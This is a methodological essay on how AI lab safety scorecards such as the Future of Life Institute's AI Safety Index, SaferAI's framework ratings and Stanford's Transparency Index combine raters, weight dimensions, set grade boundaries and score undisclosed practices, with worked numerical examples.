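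## Combining raters and dimensions into a total

Even when the evidence is settled, a lab's total can move by several points depending on who scored it and how the publisher combined the scores.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who answer yes-or-no questions at random will still agree about half the time, so an agreement rate of 80% is less impressive than it sounds. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It measures how far the raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

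kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, answer the same 100 questions and each say yes to 40. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes to 16% of the questions (40% × 40%) and both say no to 36% (60% × 60%), so chance agreement is 52%. They actually agree on 80 questions, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

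The table adds a third invented rater, Carla, and a second set of questions about practices that almost no lab has.

| | Ana and Ben | Ana and Carla | Ana and Ben on rare practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Both say no | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Only Ana says yes | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Only the other rater says yes | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 56% | 90.5% |
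| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

On the rare practices, Ana and Ben agree 90% of the time, but only because both nearly always say no. They never agree that a lab has the practice. Lab scorecards contain many indicators that almost every lab fails, so a high agreement rate can be misleading. Small changes in the ratings can move kappa a lot in these cases (replacing two lone yeses with one shared yes would raise it to 0.16), so publishers should print the counts as well.

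For the first Transparency Index in 2023, Stanford CRFM reported 85.2% agreement on 1,000 pairs of company and indicator, with a kappa of 0.67, which implies chance agreement of about 55%. Wan and colleagues report agreement of 85.3% for 2024 and 89.4% for 2025. Kappa for 2025 is roughly 0.78 if both raters awarded points about as often as the final scores imply. The same assumption gives 0.68 for 2023, close to the published figure, but only about 0.51 for the White House commitments study, which had 75.6% agreement and an average score of 53%. The gap between the two projects is therefore wider after correcting for chance agreement than it is in the raw rates.

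According to Stanford CRFM, most disagreements in 2023 arose because one researcher had missed something or the two had read an indicator slightly differently. The researchers settled both kinds by discussion. Discussion works well for a missed document, but a difference in reading will recur with the next lab unless somebody rewrites the indicator. Publishers should also calculate agreement before the discussion, because afterwards it is 100% by design.

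Raters can agree on a score that is wrong. After the discussions in 2023, eight companies together contested about 70 scores and gained about 10 points. The small gain is reassuring, although companies had no reason to contest scores that were too high.

Ordinary kappa also treats a disagreement between 0 and 25 the same as one between 0 and 100. A scorecard with several anchors should use *weighted kappa*, which gives larger disagreements more weight.

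### Strict and lenient raters

Ana agrees with Ben and Carla equally often, disagreeing with each on 20 questions. Ana and Ben each say yes to 10 questions on which the other says no, which suggests scattered mistakes. But Carla is stricter than Ana in all 20 of their disagreements. The technical term for a rater's strictness is *severity*.

If Carla scores every lab, her severity lowers all the scores but mostly doesn't change their order. If she scores only some labs, those labs lose points because they happened to get her as a rater. The simplest precaution is to have the same raters score every lab on a given dimension.

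SaferAI more or less did this. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score all the companies on risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another score them all on governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every score for consistency between companies and for sound reasoning, and the team repeated the process until disagreements were "minimal".

This protects the ranking better than it protects comparisons between dimensions. If the governance scorer was 8 points more generous than the other scorer, every company's total would be 2 points too high and the order would be the same. But different people gave Anthropic its 49% on governance and its 21% on risk analysis, and a check for consistency between companies wouldn't necessarily reveal that one scorer was more generous.

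Reviewers who start from somebody else's score also tend to stay near it, so "minimal" remaining disagreement doesn't show how far apart independent raters would have been. SaferAI could find out by asking a new rater to score 100 of the 780 company-criterion pairs without seeing the existing scores.

### The Future of Life Institute's panel

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition, seven reviewers gave companies letter grades, each only in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

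This makes sense, since an expert on whistleblowing law may have little to say about interpretability research. But it gives some reviewers more influence than others. Suppose everyone on the panel would give the invented Lab A a B (3.0) in every domain, except one strict reviewer who would give it a C (2.0).

| What the strict reviewer grades | Lab A's overall score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.00 |
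| One domain, with six other reviewers | 2.98 |
| One domain, with two other reviewers | 2.94 |
| Three domains, with two other reviewers each | 2.83 |
| All six domains, with six other reviewers each | 2.86 |

The strict reviewer lowers Lab A's score more by grading half the domains in small groups than by grading all of them with the full panel. A B requires 3.0 on the institute's scale, so Lab A drops to a B- in every row except the first.

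In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers for each domain. Its description of the July 2026 grading includes neither a minimum nor the number of reviewers per domain. The individual grades are also confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much one strict reviewer affected the result.

Reviewers appear to grade all the companies in their domains, so a strict reviewer should lower everybody's scores, but not equally, because a company that already has an F can't go lower. This tends to shrink the gap between the leaders and the rest. Strictness could also explain part of the difference between domains. Existential Safety has the lowest grades, and readers can't rule out that its reviewers were harsher, although the institute's account of the companies' plans gives plenty of other reasons for low grades.

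The institute could estimate each reviewer's severity itself. If a reviewer's grades average 0.5 below other reviewers' grades for the same companies *in the same domains*, the institute could add 0.5 to each of that reviewer's grades and see whether any overall grade changes. Comparing reviewers' averages across different domains wouldn't work, because someone who grades only Existential Safety will have a low average even if they are lenient.

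I would be wary of publishing only the adjusted grades, though — the strict reviewer may be the one who has understood the evidence.

 

### Choosing weights

The publisher also has to decide how much each dimension counts. Stelling and colleagues gave each of their 65 criteria a fixed weight based on their own view of its importance, and then counted the four dimensions equally. Anthropic finished one point ahead of OpenAI:

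| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| **Total, equal weights** | **34%** | **33%** |
| **Total, governance counted half** | **32%** | **33%** |

Anthropic comes first with equal weights, but OpenAI would come first if governance had less than about 70% of the weight of each other dimension. Equal weights are a reasonable choice, but so are many others, and Anthropic doesn't lead under all of them.

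The Future of Life Institute sets no weights within a domain, so a reviewer can decide that one fact outweighs everything else. As a result, two reviewers can agree on every fact and still give different grades. The institute acknowledges this tension between expert discretion and consistency.

It weights all domains equally, but Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each one in Existential Safety counts two and a half times as much as each one in Information Sharing. One of the ten Information Sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

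Equal weights don't give domains equal influence on the ranking. Grades for Information Sharing run from D- to B+, a spread of about 2.6 grade points, while those for Existential Safety run only from F to D+, or about 1.3. Information Sharing therefore separates the companies more. A publisher could stretch every domain to the same spread, but each company's score would then depend on how the others did. On an absolute scale, it is better to leave the spreads alone, because stretching them would hide the fact that every company does badly on existential safety.

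Weights can also reflect a worldview that some readers don't share. When AI Lab Watch first appeared, one commenter objected that it focused too much on rogue AI and too little on biological catastrophes. The commenter thought a site about extreme risks should be open about treating loss of control as the main one. They also complained that closely related work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) earned points in three places.

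Someone who believes that loss of control is the greatest danger should give it the most weight, and readers who disagree can discount the total. But counting the same work three times is a mistake whatever one's priorities, because it makes the real weights differ from the published ones.

Another commenter asked for a version that let readers change the weights, and the site's author agreed to make a spreadsheet. Every publisher should offer one, fix its own weights before seeing any scores, and report whether the labs' order changes under a few other plausible weightings.

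### When a good score makes up for a bad one

In a plain average, 20 extra points on one dimension cancel out 20 missing points on another. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the practices work together. If either of two practices is enough, the lab should get the higher of the two scores. Stelling and colleagues do this for some criteria, so a company with weak internal evaluations can still get full marks by commissioning strong ones from outsiders. If each practice adds something of its own, an average is fine. But if one failure can undo everything else, the lowest score matters most. For example, careful testing before release won't help much if anyone can steal the model.

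Four companies in SaferAI's ratings show how much an average can hide. The last column gives the *geometric mean*, which is the fourth root of the product of each company's four scores.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% | 15.9% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% | 17.1% |
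| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 13.9% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% | 14.9% |

xAI and NVIDIA have the same published total, but xAI has only 5% on risk treatment, which covers the measures that are supposed to keep a dangerous model under control. The geometric mean puts NVIDIA a point ahead because it penalises uneven scores. It also separates Amazon from Microsoft.

However, the geometric mean has two problems. A single 0 makes the whole total 0, so a lab with 90, 90 and 0 would tie with one that had three zeros. If the publisher replaces the 0 with a small number, the first lab's total still depends heavily on the number chosen. It is 20 with a 1 and 34 with a 5. The geometric mean also treats a rise from 10 to 20 as equal to one from 40 to 80. This makes sense for money but not for these scores, because the distances between anchors are only a convention.

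A minimum requirement is easier to explain. For example, a publisher could cap the total at 50 if any dimension is below 30. Here are the two invented labs again, on three dimensions:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 75 | 25 |
| Security | 60 | 70 |
| Governance | 40 | 65 |
| **Average** | **58.3** | **53.3** |
| **Geometric mean** | **56.5** | **48.5** |
| **Total with the cap** | **58.3** | **50** |

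The cap shows readers that something is wrong at Lab B, but it also means that a small difference in one score can change the total sharply. If Lab B had scored 30 for outside testing instead of 25, the cap would not apply and its total would be 55. The cap also needs a rule for uncertain scores. Lab B's true score for outside testing could be anywhere from 0 to 55, so the raters don't know whether it is below 30. Until they know, the publisher could leave the total uncapped and mark it "minimum not shown".

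For most scorecards, a plain average with the lowest dimension printed beside it is probably enough, as in "58, lowest: governance 40". This takes up little space, and readers don't need to understand roots to read it.

### Grade boundaries

Publishers who turn totals into letters add another source of error. The Future of Life Institute gives a company the highest grade whose value it has reached. A B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3, so Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would have changed six of the nine results:

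| Company | Score, July 2026 | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Neither rule is wrong, but two of the edition's most quotable findings depend on which one is used. If scores had been rounded to the nearest grade, one company would have got above a C+, and one would have failed instead of three.

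The report's results table grades OpenAI's 2.28 as a C, which follows from the boundaries, but the accompanying text calls it a C+. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31, just above the boundary for a C+. The fall of 0.03 therefore lowered the company's grade in the table to a C, with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but kept its C and has no arrow.

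One reviewer could easily account for 0.03 points. If three people grade a domain and one gives a C instead of a B-, the overall score drops by 0.04. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined.

Readers can't recover the overall scores from the published domain grades either. OpenAI's six letter grades average 2.10, below its overall score of 2.28, because each domain grade was rounded down.

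Suppose four reviewers grade each domain and their grades typically differ from the group's average by half a point. If these differences are unrelated, the overall score has a standard error of about 0.1, several times the distance from Anthropic's score to a B- or from OpenAI's to a C+. The half point is a guess, and the real error is probably larger, since a strict reviewer tends to be strict in several domains. Reviewer error is much less likely to explain the gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta. Publishers who want letter grades should print the number next to them, as the institute does, and treat scores very close to a boundary, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, as borderline.

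### Ranges on totals

A total should carry its own range, based on the confidence levels of the scores behind it. With the ranges stipulated earlier, which should hold 80% of the time, the two invented labs look like this:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 75 ± 5 | 25 ± 30 |
| Security | 60 ± 15 | 70 ± 15 |
| Governance | 40 ± 15 | 65 ± 15 |
| **Average** | **58.3 ± 7.3** | **53.3 ± 12.2** |

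If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some scores will be too high and others too low. The range for the average is then the square root of the sum of the three squared ranges, divided by the number of dimensions. For Lab A, that is √(5² + 15² + 15²) ÷ 3, or 7.3.

The difference between the labs is 5 points. Its range is √(7.3² + 12.2²), or about 14, so Lab A could be anywhere from 9 points behind to 19 points ahead. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that Lab A is really ahead is about two in three. That is too weak to establish the order, and the publisher should list the labs as tied. (This is an approximation, because Lab B's 25 can't fall below 0.)

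The largest uncertainty is in Lab B's score for outside testing. If its testers published an account that confirmed the score of 25 and narrowed the range to ±5, the difference between the labs' averages would still be 5 ± 10. But if the account justified a score of 50, Lab B's average would rise to 61.7, ahead of Lab A's.

Errors aren't always independent. One misleading document from Lab B could inflate all three of its scores, and errors in the same direction don't cancel. In the extreme case, where each lab's errors are perfectly correlated, the ranges grow to ±11.7 for Lab A and ±20 for Lab B, and the difference becomes 5 ± 23.

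Errors that affect both labs equally cancel out when the labs are compared. If a strict rater took 10 points off every score for both labs, the difference would still be 5.

Two totals can differ by more than their combined error even when their ranges overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is too cautious a test. For example, 60 ± 7 and 50 ± 7 overlap between 53 and 57, but if the errors are independent, the difference is 10 ± 9.9, which just excludes a tie. Publishers should calculate the range of the difference for any pair of labs whose order they intend to announce.

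## Comparing labs that disclose different amounts

When raters find nothing about a practice at a lab, the lab may not have the practice, may have it but keep it private, or may have described it somewhere they didn't look. All three leave the same gap on a scorecard. The Future of Life Institute says it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. SaferAI's ratings can underrate quiet labs and overrate those that break their promises. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't separate these cases without independent audits.

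Raters sometimes miss material that labs have published. For the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search. Most of what the agent added concerned events after a model's release, which companies tend to describe in scattered places. Of the 36 indicators on this topic, the agent found additional information for 14 at Alibaba and 12 at Mistral. Both companies are based outside the United States, where the whole scoring team works.

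Some labs say openly that they are withholding information. Google did so on 30 of the index's 100 indicators and gave specific reasons for some of them. For example, it said that figures on computing power could help competitors reverse-engineer its models. That may be true, although IBM earned every point for disclosing how it built its own model. Google must have used computing power even if it doesn't disclose how much, but it could have skipped outside testing, so silence about testing is harder to interpret.

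### Five ways to treat a gap

Suppose a publisher scores the two invented labs on ten equally weighted indicators. Lab A documents all ten and averages 60. Lab B documents six and averages 50 on them, with two scores of 75, two of 50 and two of 25. Its scores on the other four are unknown.

The publisher has five options:

- **Score the gaps 0.** Lab B's six scores add up to 300, so its total is 300 ÷ 10, or 30.
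- **Drop the gaps.** The total is 300 ÷ 6, or 50. This is the same as assuming that Lab B would also average 50 on the four unknown indicators.
- **Estimate them from similar labs.** If comparable labs average 40 on these four, Lab B's total is (300 + 160) ÷ 10, or 46.
- **Give bounds.** The total is 30 if all four are really 0, and 70 if all four are really 100.
- **Report disclosure as its own score.** Lab B gets 50 for the practices that raters can see and, separately, 6 out of 10 for disclosure.

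The choice also affects what Lab B will publish next year. Suppose it withholds the evidence behind its two 25s and changes nothing else:

| Treatment | Lab B now | After hiding its two lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score the gaps 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Drop the gaps | 50 | 62.5 |
| Estimate from similar labs | 46 | 49 |
| Give bounds | 30–70 | 25–85 |
| Report disclosure separately | 50, with 6 of 10 disclosed | 62.5, with 4 of 10 disclosed |

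If the publisher leaves unanswered questions out of the score, Lab B overtakes Lab A's 60 by publishing less. This also penalizes honesty, because a lab that admits it has no outside testing gets a 0 for that question, while a lab that doesn't answer has the question excluded. Leaving questions out is right when they don't apply to a lab, but it is a poor choice when the lab hasn't answered them.

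The main advantage of scoring undocumented practices as zero is that it encourages labs to publish. But it also rewards statements that take little effort. If Lab B wrote one vague sentence about each of its four undocumented practices and got 25 for each, its total would rise from 30 to 40. Anchors that require outside confirmation for any score above 25 limit this gain but don't eliminate it.

If a publisher estimates a lab's missing score by averaging similar labs, the estimate is likely to be too high, because the average can only include labs that disclosed something, and those labs probably have better results. It also isn't clear which labs are similar when there are only about a dozen to choose from. And any lab that expects to score below the average gains by not disclosing.

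Bounds require the fewest assumptions, but the resulting range can be too wide to be very useful. Lab A's 60 falls inside Lab B's range of 30–70, so the publisher can't say which lab is ahead. Lab B's range would be even wider if it included the confidence ranges for its six available scores. There are a few ways to make the range more useful.

The publisher can calculate what Lab B would need to catch up. To reach 60, it would have to average 75 on the four unknown indicators, after averaging 50 on the six it documented. Most readers will find that unlikely, and those who disagree can see how high an average they are assuming.

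Raters can also narrow the range with partial knowledge. For example, they may not know whether a practice exists but know that no outsider has confirmed it, which rules out a score above 50 on that indicator. If this is true of two of the four unknown indicators, Lab B's maximum falls from 70 to 60, so it can at best tie with Lab A.

Finally, the publisher can compare the labs on the six indicators that both have documented. If Lab A averages 55 on those six, its lead shrinks from 10 points to 5. This is fairer than comparing Lab A's ten indicators with Lab B's six, but Lab B still chose which six to document.

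For most scorecards, the best entry for Lab B is probably "30–70, 6 of 10 indicators scored", with the required 75 in a note. A publisher that wants to encourage openness can also score disclosure as a separate dimension. If it adds that dimension to the total, it should not also score the gaps 0, because Lab B would lose points twice for the same missing information.

### When silence deserves a 0

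Silence is informative if labs that have a practice nearly always mention it. For example, if 50 of 100 labs have a practice and 90% of those mention it, 5 labs have it but stay silent. If the other 50 never falsely claim to have it, they are silent too. Only 5 of the 55 silent labs, or about 9%, then have the practice, so a score of 0 would be correct for the rest.

Suppose 50 of 100 labs have a practice, but only 10 of them mention it. Of the 90 labs that don't mention it, 40 have it, so scoring all 90 as 0 would be wrong for almost half of them.

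Scoring a lab as if it lacks any practice it doesn't disclose is fair for bug bounties, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. It can be unfair for programmes to catch employees who try to steal model weights, since labs have good reasons to keep the details quiet. It is therefore best for each indicator's rubric to state how to score missing evidence.

A 0 is also justified when the indicator is about disclosure itself. If the indicator is whether a lab has published a whistleblowing policy, and a proper search finds none, the lab should get a 0. The same applies when a lab has promised to publish something. According to Stelling and colleagues, six companies that committed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They should get a 0 on whether they kept that promise, but the missing document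 is only weak evidence about how well they manage risk in private.

Disclosing little helps a lab on indicators that track bad events. Reporters and former employees pay more attention to well-known labs, so a quiet lab can have a clean record because nobody has looked. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagreed about this in the Governance and Accountability domain. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F, so the lack of reports can't have raised their grades much.

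The institute's description of its grading includes no rule for such cases. A simple rule would be to give credit for a clean record only if someone independent could have found problems, and to write "unknown" otherwise.

### Companies that wrote their own reports

The Transparency Index offers the best evidence of how much scores depend on who prepares a company's report. In the 2025 edition, the seven companies that wrote their own reports had an average final score of 54, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the index team compiled from public sources.

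Wan and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that companies use their own reports to reveal information outsiders couldn't have found. On 59% of the indicators about building a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the indicators about the model itself and 22% of those about its use after release.

The second explanation is that companies that decline to write a report are less open in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators on which a company can score only by making something public, such as the model's weights or a change log. The index team could have found all of this without the companies' help. Companies that wrote reports still did better, averaging 4.6 points out of 6, compared with 3.5 for those that didn't.

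Business model is a third possible cause. Four of the 13 companies (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) sell mainly to other businesses, and all four wrote their own reports. Without them, the average for companies that wrote their own reports falls from 54 to 36, leaving only Google, OpenAI and Meta in that group. Their lead over the companies that didn't, which average 25, shrinks from 29 points to about 11.

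Writing the report may not have caused even those 11 points. Companies that signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including xAI, which signed only part of it, score 11.2 points higher on average than those that didn't. But Wan and colleagues believe the Code came out too recently to have influenced the scores. With 13 companies, two groups can evidently differ by this much even when the factor used to divide them didn't cause the difference.

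Changes in scores over time give mixed evidence. Between 2023 and 2024, the index kept the same 100 indicators but began asking companies to submit reports, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to these disclosures. The companies scored also changed, but the new disclosures are hard to explain without the request for reports.

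Two companies then stopped writing their own reports, and their scores fell in 2025, Anthropic's by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. But Meta continued to write its own report and still lost 29 points, and the indicators had changed by then. Anthropic's team discussed its draft with the raters at length, and Anthropic's score of 46 was the highest of any company that doesn't sell mainly to businesses, so a company can make up for not writing a report by engaging later.

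How a company takes part probably affects its score by at least several points, but nobody can subtract a fixed amount to correct for it. A publisher can still mark which companies supplied their own evidence, and treat a small lead by one of them over a company that didn't as doubtful.

### Open and closed developers

The Transparency Index also compares companies whose flagship model has open weights with those whose flagship has closed weights. The five open developers average 50 and the eight closed ones average 35. Mistral counts as closed because its flagship at the time had closed weights.

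Most of this gap disappears when the companies are divided by business model:

| | Sells mainly to businesses | All others |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | 81 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 30 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta) |
| **Closed weights** | 56 (Writer, Amazon) | 28 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney, xAI) |

Among companies that don't sell mainly to businesses, open developers lead by only about 2 points, and one of the 100 indicators is whether the weights are open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that a company that releases its weights is transparent in other ways. DeepSeek, for instance, scored zero for disclosing how people use its model.

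Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. This is plausible, but two groups in the table contain only two companies each, and IBM's 95 strongly affects one of them. One company that refused to take part told the index team that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the four such companies that did take part average 68, far above the rest.

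### Who answered the Future of Life Institute's survey

Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and they took the first five places.

| | Companies | Average overall score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | 1.83 |
| Didn't answer | Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.58 |

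Filling in the form raises a company's score directly, because it is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. If a reviewer weights the ten equally, an A instead of an F on this indicator adds 0.4 to the domain grade and about 0.07 to the overall score. The 0.07 is a small part of the 1.25-point gap between the groups. But fifth-placed Z.ai is only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so the order of those two could easily depend on who filled in the form.

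The indirect effect is harder to measure. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, so other companies can use the survey to show reviewers theirs. Yet Z.ai, which answered the survey, got an F for Governance and Accountability, lower than the D- given to Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer.

The companies may also differ in ways that affect both their answers and their grades. A lab with a large safety team has more to report and more people to report it. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh when, for the first time since the original edition, it didn't submit a response. But its missing answers may explain little of the fall, because reviewers also criticised the company over reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of minors, and found that its safety framework gave nobody clear authority to make decisions.

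The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that hardly any company wanted to take part at first, and that the higher participation "shows that they care". But they may care about their grade rather than about safety. Making participation an indicator is a reasonable way to get more answers, but willingness to fill in a survey is a poor measure of safety. The institute could ask reviewers for a second grade based only on public evidence, so that readers could see how much each company gained by answering.

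### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in the July 2026 edition, with 0.33, and told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. The company argued that its customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models, and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The Axios article doesn't include a reply from the institute.

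Mistral has a point about at least one indicator. In the Current Harms domain, the Future of Life Institute asks whether companies prevent fine-tuning (further training on new examples) from disabling a model's safeguards. A company that offers fine-tuning only on its own servers can inspect what customers do and refuse some requests. Mistral has no such control once it releases a model's weights, so the indicator's definition alone makes it very hard for an open-weight developer to satisfy.

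However, this can explain only a little of Mistral's result. If reviewers weighted the domain's nine indicators equally, raising Mistral from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.44 (4.0 ÷ 9) to its domain grade and 0.07 to its overall score. Its overall score would then be about 0.40, which is still an F and still behind DeepSeek's 0.47.

Most of the institute's other recommendations for Mistral have nothing to do with weights. It wants the company to publish a safety framework and a governance structure, and to engage seriously with existential safety. Alibaba also releases open-weight models, and Alibaba Cloud got a C- for Current Harms, only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

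Whether the fine-tuning indicator is unfair depends on what the score measures. If it measures danger to the public, safeguards that anyone can remove are a weakness, whatever the reason for releasing the weights. If it measures how conscientiously a company behaves, the indicator mostly reflects the company's choice of business model. Open weights also have a safety benefit that the indicator doesn't count, since researchers can examine the model without the company's permission.

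A publisher could score the release of weights in one clearly labelled indicator that covers both the lab's loss of control over the model and the easier scrutiny. It could then check the rest of the rubric for requirements that only a closed developer can meet. For example, instead of having to monitor all use of a model, a lab might have to monitor use on its own services and give other companies tools to monitor use on theirs.

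### Labs under different laws

A lab may also publish little because it reports to a regulator. For the three Chinese companies in its index, the Future of Life Institute gives reviewers an account of Chinese regulation, and it adds a summary to each domain's grading sheet. The account distinguishes five kinds of instrument:

| Instrument | What it means for a company |
|---|---|
| National laws and rules | Binding, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
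| Local regulations | Mostly promote the industry; companies that ignore them mainly risk losing subsidies and other support |
| Technical standards | Voluntary in law, but regulators use them to judge whether companies comply with binding rules |
| Drafts | No legal force, but they signal what will come |
| Policy guidance | No legal force, but companies that follow it are more likely to get state support |

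Reviewers who know this are less likely to dismiss a "voluntary" standard as optional, or to give a company credit for a rule that doesn't apply to it. For example, the institute finds no binding national rule on risk assessment that explicitly covers the extreme risks of advanced AI. A Shenzhen regulation requires high-risk applications to be assessed before use, but it doesn't apply to the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, but it isn't in force. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the law requires Chinese labs to test for these dangers.

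The institute gives reviewers the account as context and lets each decide how much weight to give it. It says that the rating of each Chinese company "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It also criticises the companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" on existential safety. Both judgements can be right, but readers can't tell how many grade points the companies received because of the law.

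A clearer rule would treat a legal duty as a promise that someone else made on the lab's behalf, which shows only what the lab is supposed to do. To get credit for practice, the lab would still need evidence that it complied, such as a registration, an inspection result or a violation that it corrected after a penalty. The same rule should apply to American and European labs.

The Transparency Index has a similar difficulty. American companies average 43 and the others 36, but IBM accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without it, the American average falls to 36.5. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that some indicators may assume Western arrangements. Their example is government oversight, which Chinese companies may arrange in ways the index doesn't recognise.

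### Reading only safety frameworks

SaferAI tried to reduce the effect of differences in disclosure by rating only companies' safety frameworks instead of all their public documents. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for this. Frameworks are formal commitments, whereas a model card or research paper may describe something the company did once. Some companies publish far more than others, so scoring every document could favour the larger ones. Model cards also vary in detail, even within one company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

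Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct support the second reason. *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* (Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel, 2020) found that companies rated by Thomson Reuters scored higher if they were larger, had more resources for providing data, or had more data available. Large companies may behave better, but the study raises the possibility that they score higher partly because they have staff to report the data.

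It is less clear that size has this effect on AI scorecards. Wan and colleagues report that established technology firms average 46.4 on the Transparency Index and startups 35.6. But the paper lists xAI among the established firms, and 46.4 matches the final scores only if xAI is left out. With xAI included, established firms average 41 and startups 40.

SaferAI's approach removes one advantage of size, because a company can't improve its score by publishing more research papers. It also makes the ratings easier to check, since a reader who disputes a score has only one document to read and can be reasonably certain that a practice isn't in it. For a rating of promises, this largely solves the problem of how to score practices a company doesn't mention.

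But three problems remain. First, frameworks also vary in length and detail. A criterion missing from a framework gets 0%, even if the lab has addressed it thoroughly in another document that the raters chose not to read. Stelling and colleagues reply that they picked practices companies ought to document in their frameworks, even if detailed commitments expose the companies to legal liability. That answer is fair only if readers take the score as a rating of the framework rather than of the company.

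Second, companies without a framework get no score. Cohere published one and came last with 8%, while Mistral promised one, didn't publish it, and doesn't appear in the table. A company that expects a low score can therefore do better by publishing nothing, if it minds a low score more than a broken promise. SaferAI lists the missing companies in a footnote, but it could put them in the main table, marked "no framework published", and give a 0 to those that had promised one.

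Third, the narrower scope can change the order of the companies. SaferAI puts Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which uses a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues say that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while other ratings also credit research and model cards. Rating only the frameworks removes the advantage of publishing a lot, but it also leaves out evidence of what companies do.

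The best compromise is probably to keep the framework score as a separate measure of promises, and to score practice from a fixed list of documents that every lab could reasonably produce, such as a framework, a model card for each major release and a report from outside testers. A lab would then gain no points just for publishing extra papers, and a missing document would be easy to spot.

### What disclosure laws will equalise

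New laws are starting to require some of these documents. The laws will make a lab's silence easier to interpret, but only for the topics and companies they cover.

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models on the European market. Their duties under the Act took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties could begin on 2 August 2026, according to Wan and colleagues. Following the Code of Practice is one way for a company to show that it complies. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but this doesn't make the frameworks public. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document.

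Raters outside government may therefore learn little from the Code, even if regulators learn a lot. The main exception is the public summary of each model's training data, which the Act itself requires whether or not the company signed the Code. These summaries should help because training data is one of the topics on which companies are most secretive. On the Transparency Index, they earned on average only 15% of the points for describing its properties.

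California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, helps public comparisons more. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage risks from using models internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

The Future of Life Institute lists matching provisions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026, the institute listed the Illinois law among those in force or due to take effect. The institute highlights that law's requirement for independent audits, which, unlike other disclosure duties, could check whether a lab's account is true.

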